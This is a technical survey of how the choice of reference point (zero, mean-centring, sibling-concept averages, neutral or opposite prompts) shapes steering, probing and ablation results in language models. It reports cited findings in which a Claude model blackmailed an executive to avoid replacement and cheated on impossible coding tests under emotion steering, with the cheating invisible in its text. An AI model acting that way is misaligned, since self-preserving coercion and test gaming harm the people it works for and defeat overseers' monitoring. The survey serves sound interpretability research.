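# Choosing a neutral reference point in activation-difference methods

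## Where a reference point enters an experiment

Researchers use activation-difference methods to study a language model or change its behaviour by doing arithmetic on its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To find how a model represents refusal, for example, a researcher can record its activations on requests it refuses and subtract those recorded on requests it answers. The result depends on the reference point, or what the researcher treats as neutral. This could be the average over ordinary text, a matched neutral prompt, an opposite prompt or zero, among other options.

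### Activations, directions and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A stack of layers then revises each vector using context from the other tokens, and a final step converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token (Braun 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*.

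Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through a vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each attention layer (which moves information between positions) and each MLP layer (a small network that processes one position at a time) computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the earlier layers, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it.

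Researchers look for concepts in this space as *directions*. Given a unit vector $f$, any activation $x$ splits into a part perpendicular to $f$ and a part along it, $x = x_\perp + \alpha f$. Researchers hope that $\alpha$ tracks how strongly the concept is present. Braun separates the weak claim that some concepts work this way from the strong claim that nearly all do, and judges the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers. The weak claim is enough for what follows. But an experiment can still give a disappointing result because the concept has no single direction, and changing the reference point won't fix that.

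In *steering*, a researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built their vectors from questions with two possible answers, using Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the other. They recorded the activation $a$ at the answer token both ways, subtracted, and averaged over the dataset:

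$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, which is why the method is usually called *difference in means*. They steered the model by adding a multiple of $s$ to its residual stream.

*Probing* does not change the model. The researcher fits a simple classifier, usually linear, to activations labeled for a property, then uses its score $w \cdot x + b$ to detect that property in new text. The constant $b$ determines which activations score zero.

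*Ablation* means removing part of a model to see what stops working. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set the outputs of chosen attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) and MLP blocks to zero, then measured how far accuracy fell on tasks such as addition. Zero is only one possible replacement value; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares it with average outputs, outputs on other inputs and an optimised constant.

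### Four things called "baseline"

Something counts as neutral at four separate points in these experiments, and authors use the word "baseline" at every one of them.

- Building a direction requires something to subtract. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) computes vectors for concrete nouns such as "Dust" and "Trumpets" by pairing them with a large set of "baseline words".
- Reading a direction requires a zero for its scale. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, had Claude Opus 4.1 write a sentence under the instruction not to think about an unrelated word, and found the word's representation weaker than under the opposite instruction but still above "baseline levels". The finding depends on which level counts as absence.
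- Removing a part requires a value to put in its place. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for methods that explain models' predictions, masks an input feature with a "baseline value" meant to be a neutral reference point. Ablation carries the same idea from inputs to activations.
- Judging an effect requires another run of the model to compare with. Lindsey uses "baseline" for this too, for the model's answer when nobody has injected anything into its activations.

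Machine-learning papers also call a rival method a baseline, as *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) does, so the word is ambiguous. It is clearer to use *reference point* for whatever a researcher subtracts, takes as zero or substitutes, and *comparison run* for the other run of the model.

The distinction matters because a researcher can get one of these right and another wrong. Li and Subramani's ablation needed both a replacement value and a comparison. The replacement was zero. For the comparison they removed a random set of components, equal in number and type to the set under study, since removing anything from a network costs some capacity. Their measure of importance was

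$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the chosen set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

A good random set does not make zero a sensible replacement. Li and Subramani addressed that separately by repeating the experiments with average outputs instead of zeros, and their conclusions held.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made three of the four choices in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To build a vector for one emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. They also removed from each vector the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts. To read the vectors on new prompts, they took the plain cosine between each vector and the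 model's activations, which uses the zero vector as its reference. Finally, they steered the model with the vectors and compared its Elo scores for preferences among activities with "baseline" scores from unsteered runs. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

### A worked example in two dimensions

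Suppose activations had two entries and the concept lay in the direction (0, 1). Activations average (12, 5) over texts that express the concept, (10, 2) over all texts, (9, −1) over texts that express the opposite, and (11.5, 2) over neutral texts matched to the first group in topic and style. The table gives the vector left after subtracting each candidate reference point from (12, 5), and its cosine with the concept direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The last column shows how far the first entry of an activation changes when a researcher steers with that vector until the second entry has risen by 3.

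| Reference point | Resulting vector | Length | Cosine with the concept | Sideways drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector (0, 0) | (12, 5) | 13.0 | 0.38 | 7.2 |
| Overall mean (10, 2) | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| Opposite set (9, −1) | (3, 6) | 6.7 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| Matched neutral set (11.5, 2) | (0.5, 3) | 3.0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

With the zero vector as the reference, most of the result is the offset that all activations share. Subtracting the overall mean removes that offset, but the target texts may share features besides the concept (perhaps they are all stories), and these remain as the 2 in the first entry. Using the matched neutral set as the reference removes most of that 2, because its texts also have those features.

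The opposite set does well here partly by luck. Its difference has a larger sideways part than the overall mean's (3 against 2), and its angle is better only because its concept part is twice as large (6 against 3). Had the opposite texts averaged (5, −1), the cosine would be 0.65, worse than for the overall mean, so the order of the rows may not hold for other data. Adding the opposite-set vector once also pushes an activation twice as far along the concept as adding the matched-set vector once, so an experiment that uses the same multiplier for both is partly comparing the size of the push.

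The example is also simpler than a real model, where the true direction is unknown and a vector closer to it does not necessarily steer better. Braun and colleagues trained vectors for the same behaviours on the same samples, varying only the form of the prompts, and found cosines between the vectors from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no form of prompt produced clearly better steering than the others on average.

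### When a common shift cancels

Some measurements don't depend on where the zero vector lies. One way to test this is to imagine a copy of the model that adds a fixed vector $c$ to every activation at one layer, and in which every later component that takes input from that layer subtracts $c$ first. The copy produces the same output as the original on every text, so a measurement that differs between the two depends partly on an arbitrary choice of origin.

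A difference in means passes this test:

$$(\mu_+ + c) - (\mu_- + c) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

More generally, adding $c$ to every activation moves a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ by $c \sum_i w_i$, so the shift cancels exactly when the weights add up to zero. The weights in a single mean add up to 1, so the mean moves by $c$. In the example, setting $c$ to (−10, −2) moves the overall mean to the zero vector. The last three rows of the table don't change, but the first row changes from (12, 5) to (2, 3), and its cosine with the concept rises from 0.38 to 0.83.

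ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, gives an example from a real model. The post averages the activations of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then lists the words each average points towards. At layer 29 the lists for all three genres begin with the same seven words, among them "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After subtraction of the overall mean, the fantasy list starts with "Elven" and the science-fiction list with "cosmic".

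Readings along a direction shift as well. Measured along (0, 1) from the zero vector, the target, neutral and opposite averages in the example score 5, 2 and −1. The neutral texts get a positive score for a concept they don't express. Measured from the neutral average, the scores are 3, 0 and −3. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, write the general form, with $r$ the direction and $x_0$ the reference point, as

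$$\alpha = \frac{r \cdot (x - x_0)}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

and base on it a steering method, affine concept editing. Moving $x_0$ changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking of texts survives and a probe with a freshly fitted constant $b$ can absorb the change.

Cosines are more sensitive to the reference point, because they divide by the activation's length. An activation at (4, 3) has less of the concept than the target average at (12, 5) (3 against 5), but its cosine with the concept is higher, at 0.60 against 0.38. Shifting both by (−10, −2) reverses the order, to 0.16 against 0.83. Cosine readings therefore need some care even when the direction comes from a clean subtraction. Sofroniew and colleagues read their emotion vectors on twelve prompts, including one about a dog's death and one about a coworker who steals credit, and found the "loving" vector active on all twelve.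 They take this as consistent with a tendency towards empathetic replies. That may well be right, but an offset shared by all the activations and pointing partly along "loving" would also produce a positive reading on every prompt. Readings on flat, unemotional requests would help separate the two explanations.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, fails the test if the researcher forgets to subtract the mean first. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the quantity that the uncentred version maximises is

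$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v \cdot x_i)^2 = (v \cdot \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v \cdot x)$$

and a large mean $\mu$ swamps the variance. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, measured this in a Qwen3-0.6B model that they trained themselves. Late in training, in a deep layer, the cosine between the mean activation and the top uncentred direction approached 0.99. Anyone who took that direction for a concept would have found the average.

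Zero ablation depends on the origin in the same way. Setting a component's output $h$ to zero changes the residual stream by $-h$, which includes any constant part that the component adds on every input. Replacing $h$ with its average $\mu_h$ instead changes the stream by $\mu_h - h$, so that constant part cancels.

All of this assumes that both sets of activations contain the same offset, so that subtraction removes it. The offset varies from layer to layer, so both sets must come from the same layer. The offset also may not cancel if a researcher averages one set over final tokens and the other over all tokens.

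### Why zero looks neutral

Zero is a reasonable first guess for the reference point. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so zeroing a component's output amounts to deleting it. Zero also doesn't have to be estimated from data. *BEExAI* uses it for input features because, in practice, it tends to give a prediction near zero.

Adding zero to an activation changes nothing, but setting the activation to zero puts the model in a state that it may never reach on ordinary text, which researchers call *off-distribution*. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that a value of zero for a single component can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal to the components that receive it. How unusual zero is depends on the network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in image classifiers, setting units to zero does significantly less damage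 than setting them to their average values. One plausible reason is that many units in these networks output exactly zero much of the time.

In language models the zero vector is often far from typical activations. Jorgensen and colleagues tested this by averaging the cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which would be near zero if activations were spread evenly around the origin. They found a consistent offset from the origin in the residual stream of all four sizes of GPT-2, and a substantial one in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B. The offset in Llama 2 was much smaller but still present. Marshall and colleagues also object that zero poorly represents the absence of a behaviour, because most behaviours in a network are typically present to some degree.

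Nobody has firmly established why the offset exists. In GPT-2 XL it is small at first and grows after the first layer, so the token vectors alone can't account for it. ojorgensen guesses that it has to do with layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. Without an offset, a faint trace of a concept, $0.5f$, and a strong one, $5f$, would become identical after rescaling. Adding the offset (10, 2) from the two-dimensional example keeps them distinct, because they become (10, 2.5) and (10, 7), whose cosines with the concept are 0.24 and 0.57. If this is right, the offset lets the model represent how strongly a concept is present, and zero is a poor reference point for measuring that strength.

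Cao and colleagues observed the offset growing during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. They measured it by dividing the length of the mean activation by the root-mean-square length of all the activations. This ratio is 0 when the activations centre on zero and 1 when they are all identical. Computing it for any model takes one pass over a sample of text, which also gives the average that a researcher would subtract to remove the offset.

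## Building a direction by subtracting an average

The simplest way to remove the offset that activations share is to subtract the average activation over a broad sample of text. Jorgensen and colleagues introduced this method for steering in 2023 and called it *mean-centring*. Researchers still subtract an average, but often a different one: the mean over the whole dataset that the target examples came from, over related concepts, or over a list of unrelated words. The choice matters because subtraction removes whatever the average has in common with the target examples.

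### The original method

Jorgensen and colleagues treat an activation as a concept plus a centre. At a given layer,

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + m + e_i$$

where $f$ is the concept's direction, $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the text expresses the concept, $m$ is the offset present in every activation, and $e_i$ is everything else. Averaging over many target texts gives $\bar\alpha f + m$, as long as the $e_i$ cancel out. Averaging over a sample of the model's training data gives roughly $m$. The difference is $\bar\alpha f$, which serves as the steering vector.

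Ordinary text also expresses the concept a little, so the second average isn't exactly $m$. If ordinary text expresses it with average strength $\beta$, the result is $(\bar\alpha - \beta) f$, a shorter vector in the same direction, so this does no harm. The assumption that the $e_i$ cancel is riskier, because any other feature that all the target texts share, such as being ten-line stories by one model, mostly stays in the vector.

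For GPT-2, Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 web texts from an open reconstruction of the model's training data as the training sample. They averaged activations over all token positions at one layer, then added a multiple of the difference at the final token position as the model generated text.

They first tested whether centring helps reduce toxicity. They gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 toxic comments and scored its completions with two classifiers, one for toxicity and one for positive sentiment. They built vectors with and without centring from "loving" paragraphs written by GPT-3.5, and tuned the multiplier for each method. The centred version gave the least toxic and most positive completions of any method they tried, including one that subtracts the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". A centred vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, but without raising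 sentiment much, so the choice of target texts affected which property changed. But neither classifier measures coherence, and several of the printed completions turn into declarations of love that have little to do with the comment.

Much of mean-centring's appeal was that it doesn't need an opposite concept to subtract. Fantasy stories, for example, have no obvious opposite. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue stories of one genre while they steered it towards another, and counted word stems that appeared in only one genre's stories. Words from the target genre became more frequent and words from the original genre less so. This shows that the centred vectors work, but the test compared them only with an unsteered model, so it doesn't show that centring is the reason.

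The clearest evidence for centring comes from *function vectors*, which are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. The simple way to build one is to average the activations on prompts that contain worked examples of the task. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples, such as "England:", should then produce "London". When GPT-J-6B was steered at layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from country capitals and English-to-French translation. Centring did not help at every layer, and it did not reliably help most at the layers with the largest offset. This fits poorly with the explanation that centring works only by removing the offset, and Jorgensen and colleagues leave the question open.

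These models are now very old, and the steering results are mainly of historical interest. Later researchers kept the subtraction but often averaged over texts in the same format as the target texts instead of over web text. Subtracting this average also removes the features of that format.

### When the average includes the target examples

A researcher who subtracts the average of a whole dataset is usually subtracting some of the target examples from themselves. This sounds like a mistake, but it is nearly harmless. Suppose the target examples are a share $p$ of the data, with mean $\mu_T$, and the rest have mean $\mu_R$. The overall mean is $p\mu_T + (1-p)\mu_R$, so

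$$\mu_T - \left[p\mu_T + (1-p)\mu_R\right] = (1-p)(\mu_T - \mu_R)$$

Including the target examples in the average shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. If the target examples are a tenth of the data, the vector is 90% as long as it would be if they were left out, and if they are four fifths, it is 20% as long. Common behaviours therefore get shorter vectors, and steering with the same multiplier for all behaviours would make the common ones look harder to steer than they are.

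Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a full-dataset average in this way in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They studied small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. They generated reasoning chains for 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the stretches where the model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. For each behaviour, they subtracted the mean over the full dataset from the mean over the stretches labelled with that behaviour. They describe this as a common heuristic for cases with no matched counterexamples, and it is sound because of the identity above. They also rescaled each vector to the length of the overall mean activation, which cancels the factor $1-p$. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking,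 uncertainty and example testing made those behaviours more frequent, and subtracting the vectors made the behaviours less frequent.

The identity is exact only if both averages weight the tokens in the same way. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the labelled tokens within each chain first and then across chains, so a short chain counted as much as a long one. If the overall average counts every token equally, long chains have more influence on it. Let $\mu_T'$ be the mean of the target tokens under the overall average's weighting. The result is then

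$$(1-p)(\mu_T' - \mu_R) + (\mu_T - \mu_T')$$

The second term is the difference between two averages of the same behaviour, and it can point in any direction. It is probably small when the chains are similar in length, and a researcher can avoid it by using one weighting throughout.

The rescaling also makes the strength of the push depend on where zero lies, even though the direction no longer does. The length of the overall mean activation is its distance from the zero vector, so a multiplier of 1 gives a larger push in a model with a larger offset.

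### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean across all 171 emotions from each emotion's average. This removes the general offset and, because the stories for every emotion used the same 100 topics, it also removes what the topics and the story format contribute. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and they averaged activations only from the fiftieth token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

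They found that features unrelated to emotion still influenced some readings. To reduce this, they had a model write deliberately emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and ran principal component analysis on the activations. They kept the top components $u_1, \dots, u_n$, as many as it took to explain 50% of the variance, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them:

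$$\tilde v = v - \sum_{j=1}^{n} (u_j \cdot v)\, u_j$$

This step removes the directions along which activations vary most when no emotion is involved, whereas subtracting a mean moves the reference point. It could also remove some of the emotion if neutral texts vary along a direction that carries emotional meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it smoothed out some of the fluctuation from token to token, but that their qualitative findings still hold with the raw vectors.

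The same step can matter far more in other models. Khan, Ather and colleagues (*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, 2026) used labelled Reddit comments to build vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, subtracting from each emotion the mean of the other seven. They compared these raw vectors with versions that had the main neutral component removed. The sentiment results in the table are for tweets. AUROC is the chance that a comment with the emotion scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

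| Measure | 0.5B, raw | 0.5B, neutral part removed | 3B, raw | 3B, neutral part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for recognising an emotion | 0.616 | 0.883 | 0.611 | 0.891 |
| Cosine of positive-minus-negative emotion with a sentiment direction | 0.076 | 0.717 | 0.166 | 0.664 |
| Shift in the model's sentiment score when steered | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |
| Accuracy of a sentiment probe on the eight readings | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

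The raw positive-minus-negative vector steered less effectively than the best of 50 random directions, which shifted the score by 0.187 in the smaller model and 0.590 in the larger one. The cleaned vector beat all 50. However, the sentiment probe did slightly better on raw readings than on cleaned ones. This may be because training gives the probe a separate weight for each of the eight readings, which lets it cancel a disturbance shared by all of them, while a fixed steering vector can't.

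At the layers Khan and colleagues used, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. A component that large is unlikely to be about meaning. One possible cause is the first token of each comment, which in many transformers has an enormous activation. Because Khan and colleagues averaged over all tokens in each comment, a huge first activation would make the average depend heavily on the comment's length, and emotions whose comments tend to be shorter would get a vector that mostly encodes shortness. Sofroniew and colleagues would have avoided this problem by starting at the fiftieth token, which may be part of the reason their raw vectors still worked.

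In one steering test, Claude plays an AI assistant at a company. It learns from emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The unsteered model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the average length of an activation, raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" at the same strength reduced it to 0%. These figures are for an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail the executive.

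The other test measured reward hacking, here cheating on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. On a task that demanded an impossibly fast way to sum a list, the unsteered model cheated in 30% of runs. Adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" at the same 5% strength raised this to 100%, while subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to 0%. Across seven such tasks, the cheating rate was about 5% with "desperate" subtracted at 10% strength and about 70% with it added at 10%. In an example transcript with "desperate" added, the model cheated but its writing showed no emotion, so someone monitoring only the text could have missed the cause.

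These rates come from comparisons with unsteered runs, so they are valid measurements whichever average was used to build the vectors. But the average affects how to interpret them, because "desperate" here means desperate compared with the mean of 171 emotions.

### What an average of sibling concepts imposes

Take $K$ concepts of the same kind, with average activations $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, and subtract their overall mean $\bar\mu$ from each. The resulting vectors $v_k = \mu_k - \bar\mu$ always sum to zero:

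$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k - K\bar\mu = 0$$

With only two concepts, this makes them exact opposites. A researcher who built vectors for "grateful" and "sleepy" this way would find a cosine of −1 between them, whatever the model represents. More generally, if the vectors all have length $L$ and the average cosine over pairs is $\bar c$, then

$$0 = \left\lVert \sum_k v_k \right\rVert^2 = KL^2 + K(K-1)L^2\,\bar c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

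If the $K$ concept vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, the average cosine similarity between pairs is $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.5 for three concepts, −0.14 for eight and −0.006 for 171. With unequal lengths the average can differ, but the vectors still sum to zero. Khan and colleagues subtracted the mean of only the *other* concepts, which gives the same directions, by the argument in the previous part with $p = 1/K$. Removing neutral components also leaves the sum at zero.

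For 171 emotions the forced average cosine is tiny, but many of the emotion words are near-synonyms with high positive cosines, so other pairs must have negative cosines to compensate. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotions of opposite valence (pleasantness), such as joy and sadness, have negative cosines, and some of that negativity comes from the subtraction. They also find that the main axis of variation, the first principal component of the 171 vectors, tracks valence. It correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The subtraction does not affect this result, because standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean anyway.

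Subtracting the average activation on neutral text leaves in place whatever a set of emotions has in common, which can raise the cosines between their vectors. Anthropic's method removes this shared part by subtracting the mean across emotions. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) built vectors for 20 emotions by subtracting a neutral average. The average cosine between emotions stayed above 0.35 in every model, and no pair of opposites had a negative cosine. Jeong took this as evidence that Anthropic's method does not carry over to small models, perhaps because they lack the capacity to organise emotions by valence, but the result may instead come from the different reference point.

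A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. In SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the average cosine was 0.357 and the cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.322. Jeong scaled the vectors to length 1, so the squared length of their mean is

$$q = \frac{1 + 19 \times 0.357}{20} \approx 0.39$$

If "happy" and "sad" overlap with that mean about as much as the other emotions do, subtracting it changes their cosine to $(0.322 - q)/(1 - q) \approx -0.11$. This would be only slightly more negative than the −0.05 that the subtraction forces on an average pair. Jeong allows that the models may have a weak valence structure that the geometry hides. Comparing them fairly with Claude would require using the same reference point for both.

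What the siblings have in common disappears completely. If every emotion's average contains the same component for "this text is emotional", that component is in $\bar\mu$ and subtraction removes it from all the vectors. Differences in intensity between emotions survive, so "furious" and "content" remain distinguishable on that score. But for any activation $x$ at all,

$$\sum_k v_k \cdot x = 0$$

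so the readings can never all rise together. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that made it an assistant, readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" rose while those for "playful" and "exuberant" fell. The vectors can show that kind of exchange. They can't show whether the model became more emotional overall, because the total, with each reading weighted by its vector's length, is zero before and after. The same would be true of a monitor built from these vectors, a use that Sofroniew and colleagues suggest.

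Because the 171 raw vectors sum to zero, $-v_{\text{calm}}$ equals the sum of the other 170. Steering against "calm" therefore means steering towards all the other emotions at once. This isn't quite the same as removing calm, though it does have a large effect on blackmail.

The reference point also depends on which emotion words are in the list. The 171 words include "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", and each counts separately in the mean, so emotions with many synonyms shift the reference point towards themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the emotions into ten clusters for another purpose. Averaging within each cluster first, and then across clusters, would show how much the uneven list affects the reference point.

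Researchers sometimes subtract an average to remove what the groups have in common. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) built vectors that push a model towards one of 11 languages, including Maltese and Javanese. They subtracted the mean activation over the other ten languages from each language's own mean, relying largely on professional translations of the same sentences. The sentences have the same meaning in every language, so that meaning cancels, and what remains should concern the language itself. They used the vectors to generate training data for small text classifiers. With no examples in the prompt, the steered data raised the classifiers' F1 scores by an average of 1.7 to 3.2 points over unsteered data from the same models, depending on the model and layer. They tuned the steering strength separately for each case, so some of that gain may reflect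 the tuning.

### Averages over unrelated words

A noun such as "trumpets" has no obvious opposite, and any other noun could serve as a comparison. Lindsey needed vectors for such words to test whether Claude can notice a concept injected into its activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the mean activation for other random words in the same prompt template. This removes the effects of the prompt's wording and the model's preparation to describe something, along with most of what the model represents about nouns in general.

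Other researchers have adopted the recipe with small changes. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the prompt "Here is a word:" and a reference of 99 words, then scales each vector to length 1. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts a 100-word average to read what a model represents about a word, without steering.

When the reference words are separate from the words under study, the vectors no longer have to sum to zero, and the average cosine between pairs of vectors becomes informative. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an average of 0.032 for 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using 100 common nouns unrelated to the concepts as the reference. The average would have been about −0.002 if the 500 concepts had served as their own reference. If both lists had been drawn at random from the same pool of words,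 sampling error in the 100-word average would have produced a value of about 0.01. The measured value is a little higher, which suggests that the reference nouns differ slightly in kind from the concepts, giving each vector a small shared component.

Asking a model to name an injected concept is a more demanding test of the reference point than checking whether it notices the injection, which is a weak test. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models and found that the models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the concept. The models often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". A vector that contained much besides its concept might therefore pass a detection test.

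### Checking the choice

The most direct check is to compute the vectors again with a different average. If the two candidate references are $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, every vector changes by exactly the same amount, $\mu_A - \mu_B$. A researcher can therefore measure that one difference and know how far any of the vectors could turn. For a vector $v$ built with the first reference, switching to the second rotates it by at most

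$$\theta_{\max} = \arcsin\frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

provided the difference is shorter than the vector. In the Gemma study, an average cosine of 0.032 implies that the mean of the 500 concepts lies about 0.18 vector lengths from the 100-noun reference, if the vectors are about equally long. Switching between the two would turn a typical vector by no more than 11 degrees, leaving a cosine of at least 0.98. For those vectors the choice hardly matters. Short vectors are more exposed, and they tend to belong to the concepts closest to the reference.

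When two references give very different vectors, the difference can show which feature the choice affects. ojorgensen took GPT-2 XL's average activation over sports stories and subtracted two references from it separately. Subtracting the average of ordinary training text gave a vector that pointed towards words such as "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suit dramatic fiction about sport. Subtracting the average of stories from several genres gave one that pointed towards "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The first vector still contained the style of a story, while the second was closer to sport itself. Which is better depends on whether the researcher wants the model to write sports stories or to talk about sport.

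Changing the reference can shorten a vector without changing its direction, so length needs to be checked separately from direction. Otherwise, a vector may seem to have a worse direction when it is only shorter. Scaling the vectors to a common length before comparing their effects, or testing each at a range of strengths, avoids this mistake.

Cosines and lengths don't show which vector works better. Two nearly parallel vectors may steer differently if the small difference between them damages the model's output, and vectors that are far apart may steer equally well, as Braun and colleagues found with different forms of prompt. The comparison therefore has to include the model's behaviour, ideally on a task with right answers. Jorgensen and colleagues' function-vector test is a good example, because each country has one capital and a more enthusiastic completion doesn't score higher.

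## Building a direction by subtracting a neutral or opposite prompt

A researcher can subtract the activations on one chosen text, or on a set of texts written to match the target examples, instead of a broad average. This gives more control over what cancels out, but unlike averaging, it requires the researcher to decide whether the chosen text should lack the concept or express its opposite. The formula is the same either way, and researchers are often vague about which they mean, but the resulting vectors can be quite different.

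### Activation Addition: one pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced a method called Activation Addition that needs only two short prompts. To make GPT-2 XL more loving, for example, they ran it on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations at one layer from the first. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength $c$ and added it to the activations at the start of a new prompt:

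$$h_{\text{new}} = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

The subtraction goes position by position, so both prompts need the same number of tokens. The researchers padded the shorter one with spaces. Every prompt begins with the same end-of-text token, so the difference at that position is zero and steering has no effect there.

Turner and colleagues describe the negative prompt as the opposite of the target property, but for love they suggest "hate or indifference", and indifference is closer to neutral. Weddings have no opposite, so for that topic they subtracted the activations on a blank prompt. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. Among neutral prompts, they found that repeated spaces work best and that the end-of-text token works notably poorly. They don't explain why, but it may be because the end-of-text token marks the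 boundary between two documents and so carries information that a space doesn't.

Subtracting a blank prompt worked less well for love. With the prompt "I hate you because", adding the "Love" minus blank vector left the completion just as hostile, whereas adding "Love" minus "Hate" turned it into a declaration of love. The researchers take this as a reason to subtract a counterbalancing prompt. However, the failed example used layer 10, and they report elsewhere that the love vector works best at layer 6, so the layer may explain part of the failure.

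If the reference does matter here, it is probably because "Love" differs from a blank in much more than affection. "Love" and "Hate" are both strongly emotional words about how one person feels towards another. Subtracting "Hate" cancels what the two words share, while subtracting a blank leaves it in, and the extra emotional intensity won't make a sentence that starts with "I hate you because" any kinder.

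### Contrastive activation addition: pairs of answers

With a single pair, anything peculiar to those two prompts ends up in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers took the difference in mean activations at the answer letter and added it at every position after the user's prompt. This is still a standard method, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) follows it.

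Panickssery and colleagues argue that confounds cancel because only the answer varies within a pair. But the letter varies too, and they found that activations always separate by letter. Let $\delta$ be the average activation on "A" minus the average on "B", and let $q$ be the share of pairs in which "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour. The letters then contribute

$$q\delta - (1-q)\delta = (2q-1)\,\delta$$

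to the vector. This is zero if "A" is the target answer half of the time, but half of $\delta$ remains if "A" is the target answer in three quarters of the pairs.

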